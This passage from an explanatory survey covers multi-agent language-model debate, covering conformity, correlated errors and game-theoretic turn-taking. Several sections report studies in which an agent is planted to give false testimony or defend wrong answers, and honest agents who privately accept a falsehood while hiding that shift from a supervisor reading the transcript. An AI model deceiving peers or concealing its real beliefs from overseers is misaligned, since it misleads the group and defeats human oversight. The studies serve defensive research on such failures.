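Track record outweighed status in all three models. When the researchers adjusted the two signals inside the network to the same size, track record still outweighed status by a factor of 1.4 on Gemma, 3.7 on Qwen and 14.3 on Llama. Wang, Li and colleagues similarly found that models talking to people reliably agreed with a user's stated opinion, while a user's claim to expertise made almost no difference.

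Trusting a peer's track record over its title is sensible if the record is real. In this test the record was a phrase in the prompt, which a dishonest peer could also write about itself. An agent that has watched its peers answer earlier questions has better evidence of their reliability.

Batra and colleagues also traced how the influence travels through the network. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier words. Blocking attention to the peers' messages eliminated their effect on Llama and Gemma, but removed only 80 per cent of it on Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary, which this block does not affect. Blocking attention to a distrusted peer would therefore still let about a fifth of its influence reach such a model.

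### How three debaters become one voter

Debate improved accuracy only slightly over a simple vote on the agents' first answers, by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 for Llama, which could be chance. But debate made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All three Qwen agents did so on 9.8 per cent of questions after debate, compared with 6.6 per cent after reflection. For Llama the figures were 19.2 and 11.8 per cent, and for Gemma the rate was 3.6 points higher after debate.

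A vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Give each agent a score of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents' scores. If each score has variance σ², the average of three has variance

σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3

The average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that the three agents are worth:

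*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions and calculated this number for the questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

| Condition | Correlation ρ | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 0 | 3 |
| Twelve rounds of reflection | 0.21 to 0.38 | 2.10 to 1.70 |
| Twelve rounds of debate | 0.90 to 0.97 | 1.07 to 1.02 |
| Always right or wrong together | 1 | 1 |

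Across all the questions with reference answers, debate therefore left three debaters counting as only 1.07 effective voters. Three rounds of reflection without debate left 1.27 to 1.62. Part of the dependence was therefore present without debate, presumably because copies of one model share its blind spots.

A score near 1 means that the agents' agreement is worth about as much as one agent's answer, so the group has gained only if that answer is better than before. Here it was better by about a point. A score near 1 is not bad in itself, since three agents that had all followed a sound proof would be right together and would also score 1.

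By the twelfth round, 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent under reflection. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous adopted the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases.

These models have only 8 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Batra and colleagues tested them in groups of identical models, using one debate format, in English. Larger models or mixed groups could behave differently.

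### A panel of different models

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct, which Shu could settle by running the programs. The judges were unanimous on 39.5 per cent of programs before debate and 95.2 per cent after one round, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. When judges changed their verdicts, 96.3 per cent of the changes were towards the majority they had just seen.

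Before debate, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong decisions were split votes, which gave a supervisor a reason to check them. After three rounds of debate, all 22 of its wrong decisions were unanimous. Shu recommends checking the evidence before the judges see each other's verdicts or even take a second look. The results cover only 291 of the original 600 programs, because Shu dropped any for which a judge's reply was unreadable, and these were often the contested ones.

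In the controls, asking the judges to look again without any peers produced 79.6 per cent of the rise in unanimity. Showing them their peers' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5 per cent of it, and adding the reasons raised unanimity by a further 4.3 percentage points. When the judges saw random verdicts with stock justifications, they made about as many changes as in real debate, and 89.5 per cent of those changes followed the random majority.

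Reasons seem to matter much less in Shu's experiment than in Batra and colleagues'. Some of the difference comes from the measures used, since Shu counted unanimous panels while Batra and colleagues measured how far a message shifted one agent's probabilities. Shu's judges also saw at most 400 characters of each peer's reasoning and had to give a verdict on the first line of their reply. Still, a peer's vote alone can evidently change a model's judgment a great deal, and without a reflection control, researchers will attribute to debate changes that models would have made anyway on reconsidering their answers.

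### Has the agent changed its mind?

An agent that gives in to its peers may only be repeating what they say. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of this inside four models. They used questions with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to get from the building to Spain and then to Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

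The share of answers that changed to match the peers' ranged from 8 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou then decoded the models' internal activity into words. In three of the four models, "Spain" was still detectable well above the level of an unrelated country when the model wrote "Rome". In Llama it was barely detectable until the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer from it.

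When its own previous answer was hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89 per cent of questions, up from 8 per cent. Its earlier resistance apparently depended on seeing what it had already said.

Ni and Zou do not call "Spain" a belief, because the question itself leads to Spain, and a model could represent that step and still have accepted the wrong capital. The models also represented the country corresponding to their peers' answer. Even so, when a group gives a unanimous answer, its members may have information that could support an objection none of them raises.

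### Abandoned truths, fallacies and confident falsehoods

Wynn and colleagues measured how often debate led agents to abandon correct answers, using ten different groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Agents changed from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse. On common-sense questions, all ten groups were less accurate after debate than a vote on their first answers, though several differences were small. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved. The worst result was on a broad test of knowledge, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent.

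In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly calculated that the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row on a die is ½ × ½ = 25 per cent. After reading its peers' arguments, it concluded that a second even roll has only a one in three chance, as if the first roll had used up one of the even numbers. It adopted this mistake even though it could check the argument and had in effect already done so.

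Researchers have studied whether bad arguments persuade language models since at least 2023, when *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues) reported that fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41 per cent more often than logical reasoning did, and GPT-4 69 per cent more often. Both models are long out of date.

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, studied fallacies in a larger group of 140 agents. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship once all its planks have been replaced. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each exchange, one agent tried to persuade another, which could move one step towards the speaker's opinion, move one step away or keep its own.

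When opinions were evenly spread at the start, 72 to 75 per cent of the Llama agents' changes of opinion followed a fallacious statement. Most changes would have followed one even if fallacies were no more persuasive than other statements, because almost half of the persuaders' statements contained an irrelevant reason and roughly another quarter appealed to authority or ethics to seem credible.

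More tellingly, groups of agents came to agree with whichever statement they discussed, whether it was "the boat is the same" or "the boat is different". The main exception was Llama agents that mostly disagreed strongly at the start. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), argues that this is not blind conformity, since agents accept some opinions much more readily than others. But agents that prefer whatever the question proposes are no more useful than blind conformists to someone who wants to know the answer.

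Confidence can also stand in for good reasons. In Agarwal and Khanna's *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent calmly explained the correct answer to a question while another argued forcefully for a common misconception, for example that sharks cannot get cancer. A judge from the same family of models chose between them and rated its own confidence. The measure of harm gives more weight to confident mistakes:

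weighted error = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge gets three verdicts out of ten wrong, its error rate is 30 per cent. If its confidence is 0.9 in each wrong verdict and 0.5 in each right one, its error rate weighted by confidence is 2.7 / 6.2, or 44 per cent.

All five models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood when acting as judges, often with high confidence. They did best when each side had 90 to 120 words. In shorter arguments the correct answer may have lacked detail, and longer ones gave the forceful speaker more space for rhetoric. The speaker defending the truth was always calm and the one defending the falsehood was always forceful, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from the judge's own ignorance of the answer.

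### Being persuaded for good reasons

Following the majority is not always a mistake. Suppose an agent and its two peers each answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and both peers disagree with the agent. If all three worked independently, the odds in favour of the peers' answer are

(7/3)² / (7/3) = 7/3

which is a probability of 70 per cent. The agent should switch, even without hearing a reason. If the second peer merely copied the first, the odds are

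(7/3) / (7/3) = 1

and the agent has no reason to prefer either answer. So a majority deserves most weight in the first round, before its members have read each other, and less in each round after that.

Being persuaded by an argument also requires that a worse argument for the same conclusion would have moved the agent less. The die example fails this test. In practice, researchers can compare how often an agent switches to a peer's answer when the peer is right and when it is wrong. An agent that switches 90 per cent of the time in both cases is a conformist, and one that switches 5 per cent of the time in both is stubborn. Neither is using its peers' arguments to tell right answers from wrong ones. The stubborn agent would score better on a benchmark that counted only abandoned correct answers, even though it would also ignore a peer that had found a real mistake.

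Some newer models rarely change their answers in response to a peer's argument. In Qian (2026), *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, groups drawn from three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debated 50 questions of opinion. Instructions about tone had a large effect on what the agents said. When told to seek common ground, they strongly agreed with the peer in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 per cent when told to stress-test each position. But they kept their original answer in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose its peer, the peer changed its answer in 7.7 per cent of cases, only slightly more than the 6.4 per cent without the instruction.

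An agent that keeps its answer to a question of opinion has not necessarily failed. The agents also had the same prompt and much the same general knowledge, so their peers may have had little to teach them. In one case, an agent switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information, tools or surroundings instead of instructing them to disagree.

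*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) instructs each debating agent to work through the key steps again before it reads its peers' arguments, and then to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific step with a wrong number, formula or factual claim. Reworking the steps gives GPT-4o-mini a chance to confirm its 25 per cent before it sees the others' mistake. However, the restriction on objections would exclude the sort of reason that changed the mind of Qian's agent. For example, a robot may choose the east corridor because it correctly judges it to be shorter. If a peer replies that the cleaners close that corridor at noon, the reply adds a fact that the robot had left out but doesn't identify a wrong step.

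## What happens to a group when one member supplies false evidence?

The debaters in the previous section all saw the same question, so each could try to answer it alone. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, placed an adversary in debates of this kind. One of three agents defended a wrong answer for three rounds, and the group's accuracy fell by 10 to almost 40 per cent, depending on the model and the subject. Extra rounds did not help. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the other agents about a possible adversary helped only some models. GPT-4o was the most resistant to the adversary of the five models tested, all of which are now old.

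Agents that work together often can't rely on their own knowledge, because another agent saw something they did not. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue et al., 2026) introduces a test of this situation called ForesightSafety-TIDE (TIDE).

### Five partial views of a turnip

TIDE consists of 120 stories in which characters move an object, such as a turnip, from place to place. Five language-model agents each play one character and know only what that character saw.

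| Event | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| The turnip starts in the green pantry | Ella, Mason |
| Amelia moves it to the blue box | Amelia, Ella |
| Hannah moves it to the green bottle | Hannah, Mason |
| Lucas moves it back to the green pantry | Lucas, Hannah |

The agents have to say where the turnip ends up. None of them can be sure alone. Lucas, for example, knows he put it in the pantry, but not whether someone moved it later. If Lucas, Mason and either Amelia or Ella combine what they saw, the moves form one chain that ends in the pantry, so the group can find the answer even without Hannah.

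Each run has three stages:

1. Every agent votes privately on the basis of what it saw. It can vote "unknown".
2. Every agent testifies, reads the others' testimony and votes again.
3. The agents hold three rounds of public discussion and vote privately after each.

Yan and colleagues ran each story in two versions. In the honest version all five agents told the truth. In the deceptive version a key witness, one of the only two agents that saw the last move, gave false testimony and defended it throughout. Everything else stayed the same. The false testimony took one of three forms, each used in 40 stories:

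- *An invented event.* The witness describes a further move that never happened. Hannah, for example, reports that the turnip went back to the green bottle.
- *A stretched observation.* The witness claims to have kept watching for longer than it did, so that an old location looks like the latest one.
- *A misdated report.* The witness passes on a true but outdated report as if it had arrived after the last move.

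Groups of five copies of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5 completed 360 runs of each version. In the table, a majority means three of the four votes other than the key witness's.

| Result of the final vote | Honest runs | Deceptive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the correct answer | 72.5% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the false answer | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
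| Majority for some other answer | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Of the 309 deceptive runs without a correct majority, 156 ended in agreement on the false answer and 152 ended without agreement. Most of the damage occurred when the agents read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then pushed the groups further in the direction they were already heading, raising the share of correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points in honest runs and the share of false majorities by 15.8 points in deceptive runs.

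Groups that ended in uncertainty may have reasoned correctly. The agents knew that at most one of them might be unreliable, and Yan and colleagues checked that the deceptive testimony left exactly two coherent possibilities. Either Hannah is unreliable and the turnip is in the pantry, or Lucas is unreliable and it is in the bottle. Lucas knows he is honest, but Amelia, Ella and Mason do not, so "unknown" is the most they can justify. For the majority to be correct, at least two of them would have to guess. The fall from 72.5 to 14.17 per cent therefore makes the agents' reasoning look worse than it was. The groups that agreed on the false answer made a clearer error.

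Grok-4.5 was the best of the three models at pooling honest evidence and the worst under deception, which reduced its share of correct majorities by 79 percentage points. However, its agents were not clearly easier to fool. The share of votes for the false answer rose by 38 to 44 points in all three systems, and Grok's agents more often ended up answering "unknown". Yan and colleagues ran all three models with little or no extended reasoning, so the models might do better with more of it.

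### How the false testimony spread

Every public statement in TIDE had to cite the testimony or earlier messages it relied on, which let Yan and colleagues trace each piece of evidence through the discussion. They counted a statement that cites the original testimony as one step from it, a statement that cites that statement as two steps, and so on. They also distinguished citing a testimony from adopting it, which means endorsing the answer it supports.

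In the deceptive runs, the three agents that had not seen the last move cited both witnesses about equally often, but they adopted the deceiver's testimony in 70.7 per cent of their statements and the honest witness's in only 25.4 per cent. Among agents that relied only on the true testimony in the first round, 83 per cent had taken up the false testimony by the second. Among those that relied only on the false testimony, only 38 per cent moved to using both. By the third round, more than half of the agents were using both, and fewer than 45 per cent of those voted for the truth.

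Outdated sightings may have helped the deceiver, because each story contains one or two honest reports that name the false answer. In one story, Mason truthfully reports that he last saw the turnip in the green bottle, but he left before Lucas moved it. An agent that only counts reports will find two for the bottle and one for the pantry, even though Mason's sighting is no evidence of what happened after he left.

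Removing the deceiver after it had testified helped little. In a further experiment with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The remaining four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories when the witness had given no relevant testimony, but in only 37 when it had given false testimony, close to the result when the deceiver stayed. In the last round, honest agents still cited the false testimony in 273 statements and endorsed its answer in 197 of them.

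Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, found that false belief also persists among agents that keep memories and search a shared, simulated web. When the agents promoting a fabricated claim stopped, acceptance of it barely declined. Honest agents that believed the claim wrote articles supporting it, which then appeared as evidence when others searched. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, so these articles were not the only cause. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general precautions and reduced false belief from 84.4 to 27.8 per cent, but no measure eliminated it.

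### Observers with no evidence of their own

Yan and colleagues also added three observers that had seen none of the events. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a correct majority in 32 stories, about the same as the participants' 31, but a false majority in only 18, compared with the participants' 51. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities across the whole group fell by 90 per cent, but correct majorities fell too.

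The observers cited both testimonies about as often as the participants did but rarely adopted either. In the second round they mostly went back to the original testimony instead of relying on others' interpretations of it. They could then see that the false answer had less support than its popularity suggested, but they could not tell which of the two witnesses was lying. The testimony was consistent with either one lying, so someone would have to open the pantry to find out. Observers like these are useful where acting on a false answer would be worse than not acting.

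### When honest agents pass it on

A group can also be misled about facts its members already know. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for sixteen rounds and privately asked each honest agent for its answer after every round. Without a deceiver, 0.6 per cent of honest agents ended with the false answer. One deceiver raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent.

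With three deceivers present, an honest agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round was 9 per cent if no other honest agent had switched, and 66 per cent if at least five had. Some of that increase may reflect differences between the questions, since a more plausible falsehood would persuade more agents at every stage. Honest agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 per cent of turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent, so a supervisor reading the transcript would have missed most of the change.

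Adding more honest agents gave little protection against a deceiver. An agent alone with one deceiver ended with the false answer 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent for honest agents in a group of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. The honest agents were all copies of the same model. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports that adding an honest agent from a different model family reduced the damage in every setting tested.

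False evidence can influence a group even when no member intends to deceive. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* by giving a misleading passage to some members of three-agent groups. Unlike in TIDE, false claims were not especially persuasive. Agents that disagreed with a misinformed colleague adopted its answer no more often than they adopted other dissenters' answers. The misinformed agent had influence because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. The two results may differ because Becker and colleagues' agents could often answer from their own knowledge, whereas most of TIDE's agents could learn about the last move only from a witness.

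When one of three agents was misinformed, debate did no better than a majority vote without discussion. Debate helped mainly when two or three were misinformed, and not for every model. A one-sentence warning that the added passage might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read a false passage, and had no significant effect when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the others had stated their answers, never raised accuracy.

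### Truth-tellers and investigators

Adding agents that investigate claims might help more than adding honest agents that don't. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, compared both kinds in a simulation of 900 simple agents, which were not language models. Deceivers mislead others. Truth-tellers are honest but check nothing. Investigators are honest and check what they hear, which reduces their payoff. With the settings used in the main experiments, each strategy beats one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors.

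| Meeting | Who comes out ahead | Winner's gain and loser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver and truth-teller | Deceiver | 0.10 |
| Deceiver and investigator | Investigator | 0.15 |
| Truth-teller and investigator | Truth-teller | 0.25 |

Truth-tellers score higher than investigators because only investigators lose points for checking. Agents tend to copy neighbours with higher scores, so each of the three strategies becomes more common and then less common in turn.

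Song and colleagues then made some agents permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators and observed how the rest behaved. They used three kinds of network: a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours; a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many connections; and a network that connects every agent to every other. The table shows where each intervention had its strongest effect.

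| Network | Permanent truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Permanent investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Everyone connected | 30% | about 70% | 20% | about 80% |

Permanent truth-tellers increased deception because they gave deceivers an endless supply of victims. Permanent investigators made deception unprofitable, so other agents could do well by telling the truth without spending resources on checking. Adding permanent agents beyond these levels generally weakened both effects.

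The exact percentages depend on payoffs that Song and colleagues chose, which reward agents for outperforming others rather than for doing well. Their investigators also never make mistakes. Real investigators would, and TIDE's observers show that investigators can achieve little when they have only testimony to inspect.

### Counting sources instead of messages

Yan and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition and verify whether sources are independent. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) offers a definition of independence that a program could apply. Trace each claim back to its original sources, and call the set of recognised ones *R*. Claims *u* and *v* are independent only if

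*R<sub>u</sub>* ≠ ∅, *R<sub>v</sub>* ≠ ∅ and *R<sub>u</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>v</sub>* = ∅

Claims are independent if each has at least one recognised source and they have no source in common. If one robot reports crates in the east corridor and two others repeat it, the three messages share one source, and counting them as three independent reports is *false corroboration*.

The number of witnesses a group needs depends on how many of its members may be unreliable. Suppose at most *f* are, and the rest report accurately what they saw. If *f* + 1 agents report the same event firsthand, at least one of them is reliable, so it happened. To be certain of getting *f* + 1 accurate reports, the group needs 2*f* + 1 witnesses, since *f* of them may be unreliable. In TIDE *f* is 1, so the last move needed three witnesses and had only two. A designer could therefore arrange for three robots to pass any corridor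 that matters. The robots should not all depend on the same model or type of camera, because a shared fault could make all three wrong.

Many language models do not count sources this way. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of web pages that all made the same claim about an invented subject. The two versions of each set differed only in their citations, which traced back to a single origin in one version and to two independent origins in the other. GPT-5.5 treated the claim as established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. None of the other nine models changed its answers nearly as much, and GPT-4o treated the claim as established every time.

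A model can also trace a claim's source correctly and then lose that information when it passes the claim on. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 97 of 100 poorly sourced claims as such. When it answered from its own summary, without the pages, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. Attaching its own verdict about the sources to the summary reduced this to 3. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes attaching a fuller record to each claim, listing its source, evidence, level of support and the agents that have passed it on. A later agent can then see what the claim is based on, although the record does not establish whether the claim is true.

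Agents that use such labels depend on whoever writes them. When Jiao and colleagues used a weak model to label the sources, the models that relied on its labels accepted 159 of 164 poorly sourced claims that it had wrongly marked as independent. Their test also made every citation visible, whereas a deceiver can repeat a claim without citing its source. Under the definition above, a claim with no recognised source corroborates nothing, so a deceiver gains less by hiding the source. But an agent that falsely claims, as Hannah did, to have seen something itself still looks like an original source.

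## How does trust support an agreement to take turns?

The false testimony in TIDE was about past events, but robots that share a charger every day also depend on each other's future actions. A robot that gives way today benefits only if the other gives way tomorrow. How much trust this takes depends on what a robot could gain by going out of turn.

### Turns that nobody gains by breaking

Suppose both robots decide at the same moment every morning whether to go to the charger or wait. If only one goes, it gets 3, and the other uses whatever time is left and gets 1. Both get 0 if they both go, because they jam the dock, or if they both wait, because the charger sits unused.

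Without an agreement, each robot has to guess what the other will do. If the other goes with probability *p*, going yields 3(1 − *p*) on average and waiting yields *p*. These are equal when *p* is 3/4, which is how often each robot goes in the equilibrium where both choose at random. They then make the same choice, and get nothing, on five days in eight. Each averages 0.75 a day, less than the 1 it would get by always waiting while the other always goes. If they agree to alternate, each gets 3 one day and 1 the next, an average of 2.

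Neither robot gains by breaking this pattern, even for a day. If a robot expects the other to go, it can expect to get 1 by waiting and 0 by going. If it expects the other to wait, it can expect to get 3 by going and 0 by waiting. The agreement therefore holds without punishment as long as both robots share a belief about whose turn it is.

At the start, nothing determines which robot goes first. Each day, both can toss a coin to choose, until their choices differ. This takes two days on average, and they can alternate from then on. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, point out that players can also share fairly without alternating if both follow a random event they can both see. For example, the charger could light up red or blue each morning, with one colour for each robot. Neither robot would then have to remember who went yesterday.

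A stubborn robot can still upset the arrangement by going every day, including its partner's days. It loses 1 every second day for as long as the partner keeps going on those days too. But once the partner concludes that the stubborn robot will never wait, the partner's best reply is to wait every day for 1, and the stubborn robot gets 3 every day. Each robot therefore needs some confidence that the other won't try this, or must be ready to put up with a few jams.

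### When taking the charger pays

Now suppose the dock has two sockets. Each robot either takes full power or yields, which means drawing only a trickle. The table gives one robot's payoff.

| | Other robot yields | Other robot takes |
|---|---|---|
| This robot yields | 3 | 0 |
| This robot takes | 8 | 1 |

Each robot does better by taking, whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the robots met only once, a promise to yield would be worthless. If they meet daily, they do best by taking turns at full power, which gives each an average of 4, compared with 3 if both always yield.

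Whether the robots would keep such an agreement depends on how much they care about future payoffs. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value of a payoff tomorrow relative to the same payoff today. It can also stand for the chance that the robots will meet again.

Suppose they agree to alternate, and that if either takes out of turn, both will take every day from then on. A robot whose turn it is to yield gets 0 today, 8 tomorrow, 0 the day after and so on, which is worth

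8δ + 8δ³ + 8δ⁵ + … = 8δ / (1 − δ²)

If it takes instead, it gets only 1, because its partner is taking too, and then 1 every day afterwards. That is worth 1 / (1 − δ). Yielding is at least as good if

8δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1 / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/7

The robots would therefore keep to their turns even if there were only a one in seven chance each day of meeting again. An agreement that both will always yield is much harder to sustain. A robot that broke it would get 8 on the first day, so keeping it pays only if 3 / (1 − δ) is at least 8 + δ / (1 − δ), which requires a discount factor of at least 5/7. Turn-taking is easier to enforce because when a robot is tempted to break the agreement, its partner is already drawing full power, so it would gain little.

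A two-day punishment deters a breach just as well as a permanent one. Suppose both robots take for two days, counting the day of the breach, and then go back to the turn that one of them broke. Two days of mutual taking are worth 1 + δ, while two days of the agreement, starting with a day of yielding, are worth 8δ. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile when δ is at least 1/7, the same threshold as under permanent punishment.

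### Yielding first

These calculations assume that the robots expect to keep meeting and that each believes the other will follow the agreement. A two-day version shows how strong that belief must be. The partner takes on the first day and promises to yield on the second. Let *q* be the chance that it keeps its promise.

A robot that yields first gets 0 today. Tomorrow it takes, and gets 8 if the partner yields and 1 if it doesn't. If the robot refuses to yield, both take on both days. Yielding is the better choice if

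δ(8*q* + 1 − *q*) ≥ 1 + δ, which simplifies to *q* ≥ 1/(7δ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 0.16. The partner has nothing to gain by keeping its word on the last day, since it would get 0 by yielding and 1 by taking. So *q* measures trust in the narrow sense of faithfulness to promises, even against self-interest. But the robot doesn't need much trust. The beta reputation system, which starts every stranger at one half, would put a partner below 0.16 only after it had broken five promises and kept none.

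### "I was blocked last time"

In the open-ended version, a robot can also cheat by lying about the past. For example, one robot is due to take full power, but its partner says, "I was blocked last time, so this turn is mine." The first robot was elsewhere at the time and doesn't know whether this is true.

Suppose that refusing ends the agreement, so that both robots take every day and the listener gets 1 / (1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9. If the listener concedes, it gets 0 today. If the excuse was true, its turn comes tomorrow and the agreement carries on, which is worth 8δ / (1 − δ²), or 37.9. If the partner was lying, assume it will try to take every turn from now on. The listener then takes as well from tomorrow, which is worth 9. With *h* as the chance that the excuse is true, conceding pays if

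37.9*h* + 9(1 − *h*) ≥ 10, which means *h* ≥ 0.035

So the listener should give way even if it thinks the excuse has only a 3.5 per cent chance of being true, because it risks losing 1 to keep an agreement worth almost four times as much as a breakdown.

This helps honest robots that really were blocked, but a liar can exploit it by telling a very unlikely story and still expect the listener to concede. The liar can also do this repeatedly. Ignoring discounting, a listener that loses a fraction *f* of its turns to excuses averages 4(1 − *f*), which is more than the 1 it would get after a breakdown as long as *f* is below three quarters.

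The listener can learn from how often it hears the excuse. Suppose it is initially 90 per cent sure that its partner is honest, that honest robots are blocked on one turn in ten, and that a liar would make the excuse every time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to 47 per cent after the first excuse, 8 per cent after the second and just under 1 per cent after the third, when it should refuse. A more careful liar would make the excuse on only one turn in ten. The listener could not tell it from an honest robot, so the liar could keep gaining the extra turns indefinitely.

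A milder response to disagreement makes the listener harder to exploit. If refusing an honest partner leads to only two days of mutual taking before the listener has its turn and alternation resumes, refusing when the excuse is true is worth 36.0 instead of 10. The listener should then concede only if the excuse has at least a 35 per cent chance of being true, and it would refuse the persistent liar's second excuse. A robot that threatens to end the agreement over every dispute gives its partner more reason to put up with lies.

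A shared record removes most of the problem. If the charger logs every session, the listener can check its partner's excuse by looking up whether the partner charged on its last turn. The log doesn't have to show why a robot missed its turn, because a robot that really missed it has already given up the 8 it is asking to have back, and so gains little by lying about the reason, except perhaps a more convenient day. The charger has to make the entries itself, because a log that the robots filled in would only contain more assertions. The robots could also use the log to settle whose turn it is when their memories differ.

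Without a record, the robots could agree that a missed turn is lost. Neither would then have a reason to invent an obstruction, and if both were blocked equally often, they would lose the same number of turns.

### How people do it

Hawkins and Goldstone tested people in a game with the same structure as the first version of the charger. In their "Battle of the Exes", two former partners each choose between a better and a worse coffee shop, and neither enjoys the visit if they meet. They collected data from 284 pairs, who played online for 50 or 60 rounds and earned one cent for the worse option and two or four cents for the better one.

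Pairs that had to choose simultaneously earned about 70 per cent of the money available. If they had chosen at random, as in equilibrium, they would have earned 44 per cent with the smaller prize and 32 per cent with the larger. When players could watch each other move across the screen and change course, they earned 84 per cent and shared the better prize more evenly. Among players who could see each other, a larger prize led to more stable patterns, while a smaller one left them able to coordinate one round at a time.

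People do not always end up taking turns. Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, seated two players on either side of a transparent touchscreen. Both earned a bonus for touching the same target, but each preferred a different one. Of 19 human pairs, 10 took turns, five settled on one player's favourite and four failed to coordinate. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 20 turn-takers had understood the payoffs, compared with one of the other 18 people. All nine pairs of macaques learned to coordinate, but none took turns to even out the rewards. Two macaques learned to switch between targets after training with a human partner, but when paired together they chose the favourite of whichever animal moved faster.

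### A model that saw the pattern and ignored it

Researchers usually test language models on the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. This game has the same structure as the first charger game. Insisting on one's own favourite corresponds to going, and accepting the other's corresponds to waiting.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds of this game. A player got 10 points if both chose its favourite option, 7 if both chose the other player's favourite, and nothing if they chose differently. One of GPT-4's partners was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched its partner in half the rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by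 alternating with its partner. Changing the labels, the cover story and the payoffs made no difference.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it only observed the same game between two other players. But it did not use these predictions to choose its own moves, much as the agents in TASMAN could identify the saboteur but did not vote accordingly.

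When GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it did begin to alternate, from round 5. In a test with 195 people, those who played against this version coordinated with it more often and scored higher than those who played against ordinary GPT-4.

GPT-4 is now an old model, though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this result on coordination. Later models differ a good deal from each other. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues ran the same game for ten rounds without messages and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents almost always matched each other's choices, GPT-4o's did so moderately often, and Llama 3.1 405B's remained largely uncoordinated.

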